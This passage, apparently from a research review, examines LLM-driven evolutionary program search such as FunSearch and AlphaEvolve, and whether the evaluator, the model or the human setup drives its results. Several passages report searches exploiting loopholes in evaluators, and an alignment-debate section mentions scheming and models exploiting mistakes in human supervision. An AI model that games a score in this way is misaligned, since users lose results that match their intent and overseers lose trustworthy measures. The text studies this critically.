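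A score can express a goal in detail, as one customer's account illustrates. The retailer Coolblue wanted better forecasts of demand over 28 days, especially over the first seven, and running out of stock was worse for it than having too much. Its evaluator therefore combined the two periods and strictly penalized forecasts that were too low. Coolblue reports that forecast error fell by over 5% in about 200 iterations.

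Another testimonial is weaker evidence than it appears. A laboratory at Old Dominion University used AlphaEvolve to model how death rates change with age, and says that it rediscovered a formula from the 1990s "with no prior knowledge of that literature". But AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, whose training data may well have included the formula. If so, the evaluator may only have selected a formula that the model had already learned.

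### Easy retargeting in the debate about alignment

A similar argument appears in a discussion of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what humans intend. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The Field of AI Alignment* considered OpenAI's o-series, models that use extra computing time to reason before they answer. The commenter expected them to use this time for "babble and prune", which means generating many candidates and discarding the weak ones, with an easily swapped evaluator doing the pruning. The evaluator could be a theorem prover or the model's own judgement of whether it had done what the prompt asked. A user could then redirect the whole search by changing the evaluator, a small part of the system.

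Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, agreed that near-future systems will be easy to retarget by changing the prompt or the evaluator, but he did not think this was new, since changing the prompt already retargets any chatbot. He wrote that if this remained true all the way to superintelligence, he would say that alignment had turned out not to be a problem. In that case, scheming would never have arisen, and language models would never have caused trouble by exploiting systematic mistakes in human supervision. Shah considers this plausible, but he seriously doubts that the first transformative AI systems will contain an explicit internal goal that someone could replace. When he judges alignment plans that rely on retargeting a search, he generally assumes that there is a problem to solve.

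Shah's "prompt or evaluator" leaves open which of the two does the redirecting, whereas the view discussed here requires the evaluator to do most of it. His hopeful scenario also depends on systems not exploiting mistakes in supervision, but program searches already exploit such mistakes on a small scale. Georgiev and colleagues found that some of their searches used loopholes in the evaluator, and InfoQ (2026) similarly warns users of the commercial product that the search will exploit anything the evaluator fails to measure. This behaviour supports the claim that the evaluator sets the goal, because the search followed the score even where the score departed from what the user wanted. But it undermines the hope that a goal that is easy to change is also easy to get right.

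### How often retargeting fails

AlphaEvolve's long list of successes shows that it works on a wide range of problems. This had been in doubt for earlier systems. Davis recalls that FunSearch had been applied to only four problems when it was announced, so it was reasonable to ask whether it would work on any others. AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system, never got beyond matrix multiplication. The list does not show how often AlphaEvolve fails, because a list of selected successes would look the same whether the team had tried ten other problems or a thousand.

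The white paper comes closest to giving a rate. If AlphaEvolve matched 75% of the records and beat 20%, it fell short on about 5%, or two or three problems out of 50. Even in a random sample, that would be compatible with a true failure rate of roughly 1% to 15%, and this sample was not random. External mathematicians suggested most of the problems on which AlphaEvolve set new records and advised on how to formulate them. In June 2025, Davis complained that the team had published only the 13 problems on which it had improved the results and not the 37 or more others. He also asked how much human time the results had taken, and how many attempts with different settings.

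Georgiev and colleagues partly met these requests by reporting on every problem they tried, including the failures. One failure concerned difference bases, which are sets of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n. A set's score is its size squared, divided by n, and lower is better. The best known set had 128 members and covered every difference up to 6,166, for a score of 128²/6,166, or about 2.657. AlphaEvolve could not beat this on its own, but it reached 2.639 after the researchers showed it code for an existing construction.

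AlphaEvolve also had trouble with Nikodym sets. In a finite plane with q² points, a Nikodym set is a set of points such that every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The aim is to leave out as many points as possible. When q is a square number, mathematicians know how to leave out about q^(3/2) points, but AlphaEvolve left out only on the order of q log q. For q = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, that is about 94,000 points instead of a million. The researchers then added to the prompt that the better size was possible, and AlphaEvolve eventually found sets of that size. Since the measure of success had not changed, the improvement came through the description channel.

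The Kakeya needle problem shows that success on one goal doesn't guarantee success on another, even within the same problem. The task is to slide n thin triangles over one another so that together they cover as little area as possible. For fixed values of n, AlphaEvolve beat Uri Keich's well-known construction within five to ten steps of evolution. The researchers then asked for a short, readable program that would work for any n and scored it on a mixture of small and large values. These programs did worse than Keich's construction when n was large, and the search needed hints to improve. Both the score and the prompt had changed, so the failure can't be attributed to either one.

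The choice of problems also matters. In many cases, Georgiev and colleagues could use AlphaEvolve for only one of the two bounds that mathematicians want, because it looks for examples and cannot prove that no better example exists. They found that it excels when a smooth score leads gradually towards a solution and sometimes struggles otherwise. They write that it is probably the wrong tool where progress needs a new and deep insight, and that it is not a general-purpose solver for mathematical problems. Davis goes further and calls its range "remarkably narrow" even within mathematical AI.

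Published records are also a poor substitute for the equal-budget comparison that a test of retargeting needs. AlphaEvolve's quick result of 0.8962 on the plateau problem was a new record, but Boyer and Li independently reached 0.9016 with gradient-based methods. When Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve for longer, the search found that gradient-based methods work well on this problem and eventually reached 0.961. The first run had beaten the old record but not a more conventional optimizer, so that record partly reflected how little effort people had put into the problem.

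## The views that the model, or the people who set up the problem, do the work

*Lineage Is Memory* (2026) says that researchers typically credit the gains from evolutionary program search to the loop as a whole. It cites Yang and Shi's audit of 27 systems that improve the code and settings of recommendation and ranking software. None of the 27 was compared with a random search on the same budget. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether a good result came from selection, the model's habits or the way people had set up the problem.

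The view that the evaluator sets the goal has two rivals. One attributes the search's competence to the model's prior, and the other to the people who choose the formulation, the skeleton and the score. Proponents of either view can accept that the evaluator decides which candidate wins, but they think this is easy compared with producing a good candidate.

### The case for the model's prior

Almost every small random change to a program is useless. The seed program for cap sets contains the ten-character line `return 0.0`. Replacing one character with another of the 128 ASCII characters gives 1,270 variants. Most of these don't run, and the rest still give every vector the same priority, so none changes the cap set. A useful ranking has to depend on the vector's digits, so a single change would have to add a whole correct expression or loop.

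Genetic programming eases this problem by building human knowledge into the mutations. *Evolutionary Machine Learning and Games* (2023) explains that most versions add larger pieces of code, such as an if/else statement, and treat a program as a tree instead of a string of characters. A language model can learn such knowledge from people's edits. *Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) argued that code models could vastly improve mutation because their training data include successive versions of programs, which lets them approximate the changes a person would probably make. In the main experiment, the method produced hundreds of thousands of working Python programs that build walking robots in a simulated world. The model had not seen that world in training, so what it learns from people's code can be useful even where it has no solutions to recall.

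A rough calculation shows how much the model's prior can contribute. There are 128¹⁰, or about 10²¹, strings of ten ASCII characters. Blind sampling would need about that many draws to find one particular string. If a search with a fixed prompt finds it in a million draws, the model must have made it about 10¹⁵ times as likely as blind sampling would. The million trials account for the remaining factor of 10⁶. The calculation overstates the model's share, since many texts compute the same function. It also ignores the loop's ability to build a program in steps, although the model still has to write each step.

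The timing of improvements also fits this view. *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* (Davis, 2024) gives figures from the FunSearch team for its best run on admissible sets, which mathematicians use to build large cap sets in high dimensions. The seed program scored 1,161 points below the optimum. The gap was 468 points after 840 model calls and 75 after 88,548, and closing it took 1,732,100. The first 840 calls closed about 60% of the gap. However, most searches improve fastest at the start, so this pattern alone doesn't show that the model caused the gains, and someone who credits selection can cite the 1.6 million calls needed to gain the last 75 points.

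*Greedy Is a Strong Default* (2026) states this view most bluntly, concluding that the quality of the language model's proposals drives performance. Its system uses the model to tune the settings of machine-learning methods, and the first round of proposals brought most of the total improvement on every task. Changing the acceptance rule so that the search sometimes kept a worse proposal changed the mean test score on one task by only 0.0001. But both rules used the same score to judge proposals, so the comparison can't show what effect a different score would have had.

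The same prior can also hold a search back. *Greedy Is a Strong Default* reports that it limits progress in later rounds because every proposal comes from the same learned patterns. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026) found a similar trade-off in designing neural networks for image recognition. When the model had a smaller role in planning changes, the search improved more slowly at first but made better gains later.

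### A formal account of the prior

*LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) states the view precisely. A learner receives examples labeled by an unknown rule, such as numbers marked "prime" or "not prime", and has to find a program that implements the rule. ERM, or empirical risk minimization, here means choosing the program that makes the fewest mistakes on the examples.

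In principle, this takes few examples. Suppose that some program of L characters, from an alphabet of size |Σ|, implements the rule. A learner could try all programs in order of length and stop at the first one that fits all m examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, that program's error rate on new inputs is at most

(L · ln |Σ| + ln(2L²/δ)) / m

The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible programs. For a program of ten ASCII characters and 95% confidence, about 570 examples are enough to guarantee an error rate below 10%. But the learner may have to run around 10²¹ programs to find that program. Checking each one takes little compute, and the hard part is choosing which ones to check.

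Singhal and colleagues propose LLM-PV (for "propose and verify"), a method that uses a language model to choose candidate programs. The system puts half of the examples into a prompt and asks for a program. It draws up to k programs this way, discards duplicates and any that fail to run, tests the others on the remaining examples, and returns the one with the fewest errors. The model never receives these test results, so the method is repeated sampling with an evaluator at the end.

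Let p be the probability that a program drawn in this way has a true error rate of at most ε. All k draws miss with probability (1 − p)^k. If k is large enough to make this at most δ/2, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the returned program has an error rate of at most

ε + 2 · √( ln(4k/δ) / (2 · m_val) )

where m_val is the number of test examples. The added term is the price of picking a winner on a limited test, where a poor program can do well by luck. When p is small, the required k is about ln(2/δ)/p. The length of the search therefore depends on 1/p instead of |Σ|^L, and p depends on the model and its prompt.

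This theorem holds for any source of programs, so it does not show that p is large for language models. The evidence that it is comes from experiments in which GPT-5-Thinking, with 200 examples and at most five programs per task, reached 100% accuracy on 10 of 13 tasks, including recognizing palindromes and 100-digit primes. By the theorem's formula, five draws are enough for 95% confidence only if p is at least 52%, so the model probably wrote correct programs often. The theorem guarantees much lower accuracy than this, because the added term is about 0.35 with 100 test examples and five draws.

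The model also had tools for running code, which makes its success harder to attribute to the prior. Without them, the same model stayed near chance on 8 of the 13 tasks. The tools let it test a guess and revise it before submitting a program, so a single proposal could contain a small search with its own feedback. In one logged run on primes, the model began with simple rules about digits, moved on to remainders, and ended with the Miller–Rabin test, a standard method for checking whether a number is prime.

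Singhal and colleagues expect p to fall when programs are longer, combine more parts or fit the model's training less well. One of their tasks provides suggestive evidence for this. Accuracy fell from 100% to 81% when the question was whether a number plus 47 is prime, although the program needs only one extra addition. They reasonably take the 81% as a sign that the model does more than recall familiar patterns, but one would also expect the drop if competence depends on familiarity.

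### The case for the people who set up the problem

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, argue that further progress depends more on the setup around a search than on the search pipeline. Their main evidence is that simple baselines matched or beat purpose-built pipelines in all four domains they tested.

They explain this through the search space. The formulation of a problem determines which solutions the programs can express, and so how good the best one can be. If every competent method gets close to that limit, a better method gains little, and only a new formulation can raise the limit. Experts write the formulation, and current systems don't change it.

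People also put knowledge into the prompt. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for circle packing states the best known result, suggests larger circles in the middle and smaller ones at the edges, and names a software library for the optimization. Whoever wrote that prompt deserves part of the credit for a good packing.

This argument makes it harder to separate the evaluator from human preparation. The evaluator's code has to turn a program's output into a mathematical object before scoring it, so the problem's formulation is often part of the evaluator. Two evaluators can measure the same quantity over different classes of objects, so that the goal is the same but the best achievable score differs. A defender of this view can therefore agree that the evaluator matters a great deal and credit the person who wrote it.

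Davis made a related argument about FunSearch in January 2024. The algorithm in the human-written skeleton must be able to solve the problem with some attainable `priority` function, and Davis guesses that people can rarely be confident of this in advance. He also thinks a good new skeleton is much harder to devise than a good `priority` function, and that this is why it makes sense not to have the model write the skeleton. FunSearch's developers disagree about which part is harder, saying that the fixed skeleton leaves the system the part that is usually hardest to come up with.

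Davis also stresses the role of Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician and co-author of the FunSearch paper. The size of the largest cap set in n dimensions grows roughly like γⁿ, and the best lower bound on γ was 2.2180. FunSearch first raised it to 2.2184. Ellenberg then noticed a symmetry in an evolved function and used it to narrow the search, which raised the bound to 2.2202, a gain more than four times as large as the first. Davis gives Ellenberg 99.99% of the credit for the interaction. That seems too generous, because Ellenberg found the symmetry by reading a program that the search had produced.

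Other parts of Davis's review support the evaluator view. The model never receives the skeleton or the evaluator, so he holds that the genetic loop alone guides the functions towards large cap sets, and that even an AI with superhuman mathematical ability would have no opportunity to use that ability in the model's place. His claim that nobody tells the model what the problem is goes too far, because the prompt contained a line about large cap sets. The argument is also weaker for AlphaEvolve, whose prompts can include a full description of the problem.

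Human preparation and the model's prior can both be decisive. Gideoni and colleagues used models from the Gemini 2.5 family for every method in their mathematical tests, so those tests can't show that a strong model is unnecessary. A good formulation may help mainly by bringing the solution within the model's reach.

### Replacing the goal but not the heuristics

Rohin Shah and John Wentworth (johnswentworth) disagreed about a similar split between goal and competence inside a single AI system. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth proposed finding the search process inside a trained network and pointing it at a goal of the user's choice. Shah objected that a search needs good heuristics as well as a goal. His example was A*, a route-finding algorithm that uses an estimate of the remaining distance to decide which path to extend next. If the goal changes, the estimate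 has to change too, and Shah expects such heuristics to become more specialised as systems become more powerful. If he is right, a system given a new goal would still have the heuristics for its old one and would lose most of its competence.

Wentworth replied that a general search can generate heuristics for whatever goal it is given, and that many heuristics, like straight-line distance, depend more on the environment than on the goal. Shah then described two designs. In the first, the whole AI is a single search for a single goal, and he saw no reason why training would not fill it with heuristics for that goal. In the second, the AI calls a search subroutine with many subgoals. This subroutine would be more general, but another part of the system would choose the subgoals, so Shah was unsure what retargeting the subroutine would achieve. He also doubted that anyone could easily retarget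 the search in an adult human, even if they could read and edit the person's brain.

Wentworth had roughly the subroutine design in mind. He thought that retargeting a human would basically work, since people regularly figure out how to do unfamiliar tasks at work, such as finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice. In an AI, he would change only the outermost call, so that the search could still set subgoals for the new goal. Shah accepted that a trained system could work like this and saw no very strong reason for the plan to fail in such a system, but he expected real systems to be tuned to their training domains and to rely less on search.

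A language model has some of the generality that Wentworth's reply requires, because it has learned from code written for many purposes. Some of its knowledge, such as how to call a numerical optimizer, helps raise many different scores, though more specific knowledge, such as good circle packings, helps with few. But his reply also requires the new goal to reach the part of the system that generates the heuristics. In program search, the evaluator is outside the model, so a new `evaluate` function can affect the model's heuristics only through the prompt. FunSearch's prompt left out even the scores, so the model had little information about the goal. Even if Wentworth is right about general search, the prompt may be a better place for a new goal than the evaluator.

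### What each view predicts

In their pure forms, the three views lead to different predictions about most of the disputed points, but some results would count against only one of them. For example, if repeated sampling does as well as evolution, this counts against the evaluator view but doesn't help to choose between the other two.

| Disputed point | The evaluator sets the goal | The model does the work | The people who set up the problem do the work |
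|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model or larger budget | A weaker model catches up if it gets enough extra samples. | On hard tasks, a weaker model almost never writes the needed programs, so extra samples don't close the gap. | Both help only up to a ceiling that the formulation fixes. |
| Selection or repeated sampling | On equal budgets, feeding winners back clearly beats sampling from a fixed prompt. | Sampling from a fixed prompt does nearly as well. | The two perform similarly once they share a formulation and a prompt. |
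| Human preparation | A correct score and a trivial seed program are enough. | Preparation helps when it brings the task closer to code the model knows. | A better formulation or skeleton improves results more than a better search does. |
| Graded scores | Replacing a graded score with pass or fail does great damage, because selection has nothing to follow. | The change matters little if the model often writes complete solutions. | Grading helps only if its designer knows which partial solutions lead further. |
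| The model's own preferences | They fade as selection continues. | They persist, and the search misses good programs of unfamiliar kinds. | A tight skeleton leaves them little room, and a loose one leaves them more. |
| Literal pursuit of the score | The search exploits any gap between the score and its purpose, and longer runs find more gaps. | The search mainly finds exploits that resemble code the model already tends to write. | Exploits depend on gaps in the setup and stop when people close them. |

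## What the language model contributes, and when more samples replace a stronger one

The three views imply different results when someone changes only the proposal model. If competence comes mainly from selection, a worse source of programs should only slow the search. In 2023, FunSearch's developers ran the most extreme version of this test by removing the language model.

### Random mutations in place of a language model

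The task was to find I(15, 10), one of the admissible sets used to build large cap sets. Its members are strings of 15 digits, exactly 10 of them nonzero, and no two have their zeros in the same places. There are 3,003 ways to place the zeros, so a full set has 3,003 members. A further condition on every three members makes a full set hard to find.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues replaced the language model with a mutation operator, which edits programs at random. It inserts a new variable at a random point and assigns it the result of a random operation on existing variables or random constants. The operation is either arithmetic on two values, such as addition or modulo, or one of a list of single-input operations, such as a sum, a sign or a square root. The operator also deletes each existing operation with probability 0.1, and it sometimes swaps one arithmetic operation for another or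 changes one of its inputs.

The researchers gave random mutation an advantage by tuning its operator so that it could reproduce some of the best programs FunSearch had already found. Even with those programs as a guide, they kept finding operations it did not support and had to add them manually.

All five runs with random mutation still fell at least 240 members short of the full set, although the researchers let it generate more than 50 million programs. With Codey, 2 of 5 runs found the full set within 2.5 million programs. StarCoder, which has 15 billion parameters, found it in none of five runs, though its sets were large enough to improve the best known lower bound on how fast cap sets grow. The difference is only weak evidence that Codey was the better model, because if the two were equally good, both successes would still come from Codey about 22% of the time.

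The gap between the language models and random mutation is much wider. The FunSearch run that Davis describes, apparently on this same set, got closer than 240 in fewer than 90,000 model calls. On this problem, extra samples did not make up for worse proposals. One reason may be that the operator's list contains no loops or conditions, so it could not produce some useful programs however long it ran.

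Random mutation still got surprisingly far. By Davis's figures, a run that stopped at 240 had closed 79% of the seed program's gap, though the last members are the hardest to add, so this percentage doesn't measure random mutation's share of the credit. Romera-Paredes and colleagues write that the results exceeded their expectations, and they credit other ingredients, such as the skeleton and the evolution pipeline. The skeleton contained a good deal of knowledge, because it restricted the search to sets with the symmetry that Ellenberg had noticed. Without this restriction, FunSearch did not find a full I(15, 10) either.

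### Language models against classical optimizers

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with stronger baselines than random mutation. Hyperparameters are settings, such as the number of layers or the learning rate, that people fix before they train a neural network. Each method searched for good settings for a small language model of about 50 million parameters, which trained for five minutes per trial. The score was the number of bits the trained model needed per byte of unseen text, so lower was better. Every method started from the same settings, which scored about 0.991, and had 24 hours of training time in each of three runs. This limit excluded the time language models spent writing proposals.

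The two classical methods that matter most here are TPE and CMA-ES. TPE estimates which settings are common among good trials and rare among bad ones. CMA-ES draws settings from a bell-shaped distribution, which it shifts and reshapes as results come in. Neither contains any knowledge of neural networks. Both searched over 14 hyperparameters that a script extracted from the training code, within ranges set by the researchers.

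Some of the language-model methods searched over the same 14 settings. Another method rewrote the training code, always starting from the best version so far, which makes it an evolutionary program search with an archive of one. Centaur, a hybrid, ran CMA-ES and let a language model override CMA-ES's proposal on 30% of trials.

| Method | Language model | May change | Mean best score | Trials that ran out of memory |
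|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur | Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 | 17% |
| Centaur | Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion parameters | 14 settings | 0.9766 | 13% |
| TPE | none | 14 settings | 0.9768 | 11% |
| Code editing | Claude Opus 4.6 | all the training code | 0.9770 | 5% |
| CMA-ES | none | 14 settings | 0.9785 | 16% |
| Code editing | Qwen3.5, 27 billion | all the training code | 0.9814 | 12% |
| Code editing | Gemini 3.1 Pro | all the training code | 0.9826 | 3% |
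| Random search | none | 14 settings | 0.9873 | 56% |
| Direct choice of settings | Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 14 settings | 0.9904 | 1% |
| Code editing | Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion | all the training code | 0.9910 | 19% |

When a language model chose the 14 settings without help from a classical optimizer, it did clearly worse than TPE and CMA-ES. The model that picked settings directly stayed in a narrow region and did worse than random search. Two versions of LLAMBO, a method that uses a language model to predict how settings will perform, searched too widely. They ran out of memory on 48% and 61% of trials, about as often as random search, although their prompts listed all the earlier failures. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that small and mid-sized models are poor at tracking what earlier trials revealed.

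Code editing suits language models better. With three runs each, Opus 4.6 and TPE are tied here. The paper says that even Opus 4.6 falls short of TPE, but the difference is 0.0002, about a tenth of the variation in scores between runs. The task also favoured TPE, because people had already reduced the problem to 14 numbers. TPE could not have searched for a `priority` function without similar preparation.

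Centaur shows some of what the model adds. On one trial, CMA-ES proposed batch sizes of 61 and 133,143, and the model changed them to 64 and 131,072, powers of two that suit the hardware. It also changed the pattern of attention between words, a setting whose options CMA-ES can compare only by trying them. But the model's trials weren't especially productive. In the run the paper examines, they made up 32% of the trials and 25% of the improvements. When the 27-billion-parameter model controlled 80% of trials, the mean score worsened to 0.9902, well behind CMA-ES alone. On this task, the language model worked best when it made occasional, informed suggestions to an optimizer that tracked the results.

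### When extra samples are cheaper

Two language models that someone is choosing between usually differ less than Codey and random edits do. Suppose each sample costs c and has probability p of being the needed program. Finding that program takes 1/p samples on average, so the expected cost is c/p.

If a cheap model costs $0.0005 per sample and each sample succeeds with probability 0.00001, one success takes 100,000 samples on average, which cost $50. If a strong model costs $0.02 per sample and succeeds with probability 0.001, one success takes 1,000 samples on average, which cost $20. The cheap model costs more per success because it is 40 times cheaper per sample but 100 times less likely to succeed. If it were only 20 times less likely to succeed, it would need 20,000 samples on average, which would cost $10.

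Running the programs also costs money. If each evaluation costs $0.001, the cheap model's bill rises from $50 to $150, while the strong model's rises only from $20 to $21 because it needs fewer samples. Strong models therefore have a greater advantage when evaluation is slow. When testing a single candidate takes hours of computing, as it can in AlphaEvolve, the price of the model may hardly matter.

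Buying more samples from a cheap model is not a practical substitute for using a stronger one when p, the chance that a sample succeeds, is effectively zero. If p is one in a trillion, the expected cost of a success is $500 million. A million samples cost $500 and give a one-in-a-million chance of success, and spending a thousand times as much raises that chance only to about one in a thousand. Users can't easily recognise this situation during a run, because a long series of failures could also be bad luck. After N failures, a user can say with 95% confidence only that p is below about 3/N.

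When evolution reaches a program in steps, each step has its own p. The expected costs of the steps add up, and one hard step can account for most of the total. Suppose there are ten steps, and on nine of them each model succeeds with probability 0.01 per sample. On the tenth, the cheap model succeeds once in a million samples and the strong one once in a thousand. At the sample prices above, ignoring evaluation, the cheap model needs about $500, nearly all of it for the tenth step, while the strong model needs $38. Using the cheap model for the nine easy steps and the strong one for the tenth would cost about $20, but nobody knows beforehand which step will be hard.

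### Cheap and strong models in the same loop

Published comparisons fit this arithmetic fairly well. Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve with an expensive model and with a much smaller one that cost about 15 times less per unit of text read and 30 times less per unit written. On one of the autocorrelation problems, where the goal is to keep a peak low, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls, so its total cost was still roughly 7 to 15 times lower. Beating the record from the literature cost a few dollars in model calls. The cheap model tends to need relatively more calls on harder problems, and on Nikodym sets it never produced the most elaborate constructions.

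They also found that runs with only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used cheap ones. They suggest this is because weaker models produce ideas that are worse on average but different. If so, p for a whole run depends on both the mixture of models and the strength of each.

Novikov and colleagues found similar evidence in AlphaEvolve's own ablation, a test that removes one part of a system at a time: results on matrix multiplication and kissing numbers got worse when they used only small models. FunSearch, by contrast, had not benefited from larger models, possibly because its short functions and sparse prompts gave a stronger model little opportunity to do better.

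*ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests more directly whether extra samples can replace a stronger model. It ran one loop with two open models, of 1.5 billion and 8 billion parameters, on the task of packing 26 circles into a unit square to maximize the sum of their radii. Without any training during the search, the larger model averaged 2.635 after about 33,000 programs. The smaller one averaged 2.027 after 102,000 programs and 2.099 after 307,000, so tripling its samples closed only about an eighth of the gap. If compute per program is proportional to parameter count, the smaller model's longest runs used about 1.7 times as much compute as the larger model's 33,000 programs and still scored much lower. The two models were also trained differently, so size may not fully explain the difference.

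However, small models can do very well. In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) used open models with 20 to 32 billion parameters and a loop that keeps only the best program so far. After about 7,000 samples, they beat AlphaEvolve's result on the same circle problem, scoring 2.635983 against 2.635863. They also beat it on Erdős' minimum-overlap problem, where the goal is to make the largest overlap between a function and its complement as small as possible. One model reached 0.380898, against AlphaEvolve's 0.380923, and switching to another model improved this to 0.380882.

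On a third problem, about sums and differences of sets of whole numbers, every method Beck and colleagues tried with a 32-billion-parameter model stopped at about 95% of AlphaEvolve's score. A 20-billion-parameter model later reached 99%, but they had also removed a misleading starting program and told the model what good sets look like, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the model. Their successes also don't show that many samples from a weaker model replaced samples from a stronger one, because AlphaEvolve's results came from Gemini 2.0, and a newer model with fewer parameters is not necessarily weaker.

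*AdaptEvolve* (Ray, Brahma and colleagues, 2026) tries to use a strong model only where it is needed. It drafts a program with a 4-billion-parameter model and measures how confident the model was in each word. A small classifier then decides whether to call a 32-billion-parameter model instead. On 880 programming problems, the small model alone solved 62.3% and the large one 75.2%. Switching between them solved 73.6% at about two-thirds of the large model's cost, while random switching in the same proportions solved 68.2%. A classifier that kept learning during the search did 2.4 points better than one fixed beforehand. Ray and colleagues attribute this to the remaining changes getting harder as good programs fill the archive.

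The small model, though, averaged fewer than four calls per problem and used about a seventh of the large model's computing, according to the reported cost figures. The test shows that switching saves money, but not how many problems the small model would have solved with the large model's budget.

The code-editing rows in the table above give the clearest comparison of models released in 2026. Opus 4.6 did better than the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did not, although its programs ran out of memory less often. The smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite failed to produce working code in 87% to 94% of trials. A model's general standing therefore only imperfectly predicts its p on a particular task.

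*ADAPT for Science* (2026) combined two even newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, with four search systems, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, to develop a rule for selecting candidates. The final evaluation used only the selected rule, so it did not compare the two models.

Another way to raise p is to let the model do more work on each candidate. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) assigns each island to an agent that designs and runs its own experiments between evaluations. With all three language models tested, it produced better programs than the same system without experiments. It reached the baselines' final quality with far fewer evaluations and at comparable cost. Since c and p rose by similar factors, the method is most attractive when evaluation is expensive.

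### Training the model during the search

In all of these systems, the model's weights stay fixed, so only a new prompt can change p. Some newer systems also update the weights with reinforcement learning after each batch of programs, which makes the kinds of output that scored well more probable.

In ThetaEvolve, training helped the 1.5-billion-parameter model more than extra samples did. Its average on circle packing was 2.350 after 200 rounds with training, compared with 2.099 after 600 rounds without. Even with training, it finished well behind the untrained 8-billion-parameter model. Training raised the larger model's average only from 2.6354 to 2.6360, but there was little room left for improvement.

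Wang and colleagues also checked whether the model had only learned to format its answers correctly. On another problem, they rewarded it for well-formed edits regardless of the score, and it did no better than without training. The model had therefore learned something about improving programs from the evaluator's scores.

Training can also hinder discovery. Beck and colleagues tried evolution strategies, which make small random changes to all of a model's weights, score the programs that each altered copy writes, and move the weights towards the better copies. On circle packing, this raised the mean score but lowered the best one. Among the runs with evolution strategies, the best score was highest when the learning rate was zero, so that the system sampled from altered copies but never updated the weights. Ordinary sampling from the unaltered model did even better.

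The method with the highest average score may not produce the best single program. Suppose a model has two ways of solving a problem. One always scores 0.8. The other scores 1.0 in 1% of attempts and 0 in the rest, so it averages 0.01. Training on the average score strengthens the first method. But a search needs only one excellent program, and 300 attempts with the second method have about a 95% chance of finding one.

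Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, changed the training objective for this reason. Their method, TTT-Discover, replaces the average reward with

log E[exp(β · R)]

where R is the score, E is the average over the model's outputs and β is a positive number. When β is small, maximizing this is much like maximizing the average. When β is large, the highest scores dominate. In the example, the reliable method is worth 0.8β and the risky one about β − 4.6, so the risky one wins once β exceeds about 23. Because a very large β makes training unstable, the system adjusts β for each starting program to limit how far an update can move the model.

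A TTT-Discover run trains gpt-oss-120b, an open model, on a single problem for 50 rounds of 512 samples and costs about $500. TTT-Discover reached 0.380876 on the Erdős problem, better than all the results above. It also wrote a GPU routine that ran in 2,198 microseconds on one type of chip, where the best human entry took 4,531. For comparison, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran repeated sampling and OpenEvolve with the same model and the same number of samples, 25,600. They caution that a limit on text length cut off many of OpenEvolve's responses.

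It is still unclear when training is worth the effort. Beck and colleagues found that training added nothing to their simple loop. They also tried versions of evolution strategies that reward the best of eight programs or give extra weight to the best copies, and neither solved the problem. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) found that training on code tasks peaked after one or two steps and then worsened results. It attributes the difference from TTT-Discover to how often a task gives informative rewards, but it also used a plainer training method and 320 samples instead of 25,600, so this explanation needs a separate test.

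Training the model during the search makes retargeting harder. With a fixed model, a user who replaces `evaluate` starts again with the same proposal distribution as before. A model trained on the old score is still more likely to propose programs that did well under it, until further training corrects this. The user can return to the original weights, but then each new target needs its own training run.

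The loss may be partial. Wang and colleagues trained a model on circle packing, then used it on two other mathematical problems without further training. On average it did much better than the original model, and it often did as well as models trained on those problems. It had evidently learned some general skill at improving programs. However, neither problem rewarded the opposite of what the model had learned, as would happen if a user asked a model trained to find large sets to find small ones.

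## What selection adds to repeated sampling

Swapping the model shows how much the quality of its proposals matters. To test selection, researchers keep the model fixed and change which earlier programs it sees. If scores guide the search, a loop that feeds its best programs back to the model should beat repeated sampling from a fixed prompt when both use equal resources. Published results on this conflict, partly because the comparisons use different baselines and measure resource use differently.

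### What the baselines leave out

The simplest baseline is independent sampling, which Gideoni and colleagues call IID random sampling. In this form of repeated sampling, the prompt contains only the task description, so the model writes every program from scratch. Beck and colleagues use a variant in which the prompt also contains the original program, which the model edits. This is still repeated sampling because every edit starts from that same program.

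Gideoni and colleagues also propose sequential conditioned sampling. It begins with a generation of 20 independent samples. For each program in later generations, the system picks three programs at random from those that ran successfully in the previous generation and adds them, with their scores, to the prompt. After ten generations it starts again from scratch. The system never selects parents by score, but the model can read the three scores and imitate the best of the three programs, so scores may still have some influence.

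Hill Sampling, the method that Beck and colleagues propose, selects by score but stores only one program. In each round the model writes N edits of that program, with N set to 64 or 512. The highest-scoring edit replaces the stored program if it scores at least as high. Accepting ties lets the search move between programs with equal scores.

| Method | Earlier programs in the prompt | What the scores decide |
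|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | None | The final winner |
| Repeated editing | Always the original program | The final winner |
| Sequential conditioned sampling | Three random programs that ran | The final winner |
| Hill Sampling | The best program so far | Every new prompt and the final winner |
| FunSearch, AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve | Programs from an archive, with a preference for high scores | Every new prompt and the final winner |

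### Baselines that match an evolutionary system

Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve with the two baselines that lack selection on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve white paper. Each method had a budget of $20 for model calls per problem, which gave ShinkaEvolve 500 to 800 generations. All three used Gemini 2.5 models and the same task descriptions, which contained few hints.

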